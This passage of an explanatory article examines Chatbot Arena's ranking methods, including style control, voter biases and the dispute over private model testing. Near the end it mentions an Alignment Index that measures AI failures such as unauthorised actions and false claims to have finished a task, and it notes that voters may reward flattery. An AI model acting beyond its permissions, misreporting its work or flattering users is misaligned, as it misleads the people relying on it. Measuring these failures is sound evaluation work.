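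The adjustment moved some models a long way. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The main ranking now includes style control, and Arena publishes a separate one without it.

Style control assumes that longer replies win because voters like length, not because they are better. LMSYS acknowledges that this may be wrong. A step-by-step explanation is longer than a bare answer and may also be more accurate and useful. Suppose a model's replies are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals', and half of the resulting advantage comes from better content. Style control would then subtract about 22 points too many from its score, which is more than the current gap between second and tenth place.

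The formula also applies the same γ to every voter and prompt, although a long reply may suit a question about tax law better than a request for a synonym. Arena found in 2025 that style had a different effect for models that search the web, and stopped adjusting their ranking for style by default while it investigated. The adjustment covers only the features it measures, so if voters reward flattery or a confident tone, that advantage stays in the score.

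An experiment could separate length from quality better than a statistical adjustment can. Researchers could ask a model for a short and a long version of the same reply, check that both contain the same facts, and show each version to randomly chosen voters. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose to take part, so even nine million votes may not reflect the preferences of the people who will use a chatbot at work or school.

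Voters also choose the prompts. According to Arena (2026), about a third of the votes (3,086,586) concern software and IT. On those prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1 point, compared with 7 points overall. When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5 per cent of prompts qualified. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its doctors would learn more from the ranking for medicine and healthcare, although that ranking has wider intervals because it is based on fewer votes.

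People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, so they can judge well whether a poem suits the occasion. They often judge facts poorly, because many people ask questions they don't know the answer to. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes favour replies that seem helpful but do little to ensure that those replies are correct, honest or safe.

Arena has also changed how it collects votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10 per cent of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through, and since May these votes have counted towards the rankings. These votes come from longer conversations and harder prompts, but Arena found two biases in them. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry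 calculation, as it does for style.

Arena also removes votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. This is simpler than am-ELO's approach of estimating every voter's reliability, but it risks mistaking unusual tastes for carelessness. Researchers have shown that people can change the rankings by manipulating votes, so a public site needs continuing safeguards.

### The dispute over private testing

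*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) examined about two million comparisons and 243 models, and accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. Its main complaint was that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and the copies scored 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that these scores had margins of error of about 20 points or more, so the difference could easily be chance. That is true, but a company that could choose between the two results would publish the 1069 and so benefit from that chance difference.

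The advantage depends on the number of versions and votes. If 27 identical versions each received 1,000 votes, the top scorer would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also said that the advantage fades as people vote on the released model, since lucky early votes do not make later ones more favourable. With 1,000 test votes and 3,000 new ones, an error of 20 points would shrink to about 5.

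If a company releases the version of its model that Arena's voters really do prefer, that version will keep its advantage as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will adapt their models to the site without making them better in general. Both can be right, since voters may prefer a version because it explains things more clearly or because it flatters them.

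The researchers also argued that large companies received far more data from the site. They estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7 per cent combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on Arena Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that this does not show how much a model would gain in human votes, because Arena Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment still suggests that Arena data helps a model with Arena-style prompts, which gives an advantage to companies that receive more of it.

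Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than competitors' models. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, from evaluations sold to AI developers and other businesses.

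Arena has made some of the changes that Singh and colleagues wanted. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it keeps a public list of retired models and marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. But companies can still test several versions privately, receive the results and withdraw the ones they do not want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

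The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for avoiding this point, and noted that the hidden scores would also help people judge how well companies build models, for example by showing whether a company needed 27 attempts to produce one good version. Even if those scores stayed private, publishing the number of versions tested beside each public score would let readers estimate how much luck had contributed.

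### What the rankings leave out

Arena's scores, like any based only on comparisons, cannot show whether a model is good enough. If both answers to a medical question are wrong, a voter can choose "both are bad", but the Bradley–Terry calculation that Huang and colleagues describe cannot lower both models' scores. When Arena interrupts an ordinary chat with a comparison, it counts only votes for one reply or the other.

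Publishing the share of "both are bad" votes for each model would restore some of this information. Suppose two models have the same score, but voters reject both replies in 5 per cent of one model's comparisons and 20 per cent of the other's. The second model may be less dependable, or it may receive harder prompts or be paired with weaker models more often. Differences in voters' standards would also affect the figures.

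Voters' standards may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies this on Arena because many of the models there are fixed versions that people judge over many months. If voters became more demanding of every model, the rankings could stay the same while an unchanged model's absolute score fell. A developer needs to see that fall to know whether users are satisfied, but not to know which model is better.

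A majority vote on each prompt would show whether people agree on which reply is better. Arena comparisons can't show this, because usually only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of 128,287 Arena comparisons, also notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt.

An Elo gap between two models doesn't show whether people disagree about which reply is better or agree that each model is better on different prompts. Suppose model A wins 54 per cent of its comparisons with model B. On every prompt, 54 per cent of people might prefer A's reply, or everyone might prefer A on 54 per cent of prompts and B on the rest. A leads by about 28 Elo points in both cases, but in the second, a service that sent each prompt to the preferred model would please everyone. If 15 people judged each pair of replies,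 the vote counts would distinguish the cases, because votes would be close on most prompts in the first and unanimous in the second.

Arena now publishes rankings that do not depend on preference votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents partly by how users behave, such as whether they download the files an agent produces. An Alignment Index, added in October, measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures can show that every model has a problem, but they depend on how Arena defines success. Arena's score for responding to corrections originally counted only mistakes fixed after a user pointed them out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count replies that were right the first time.
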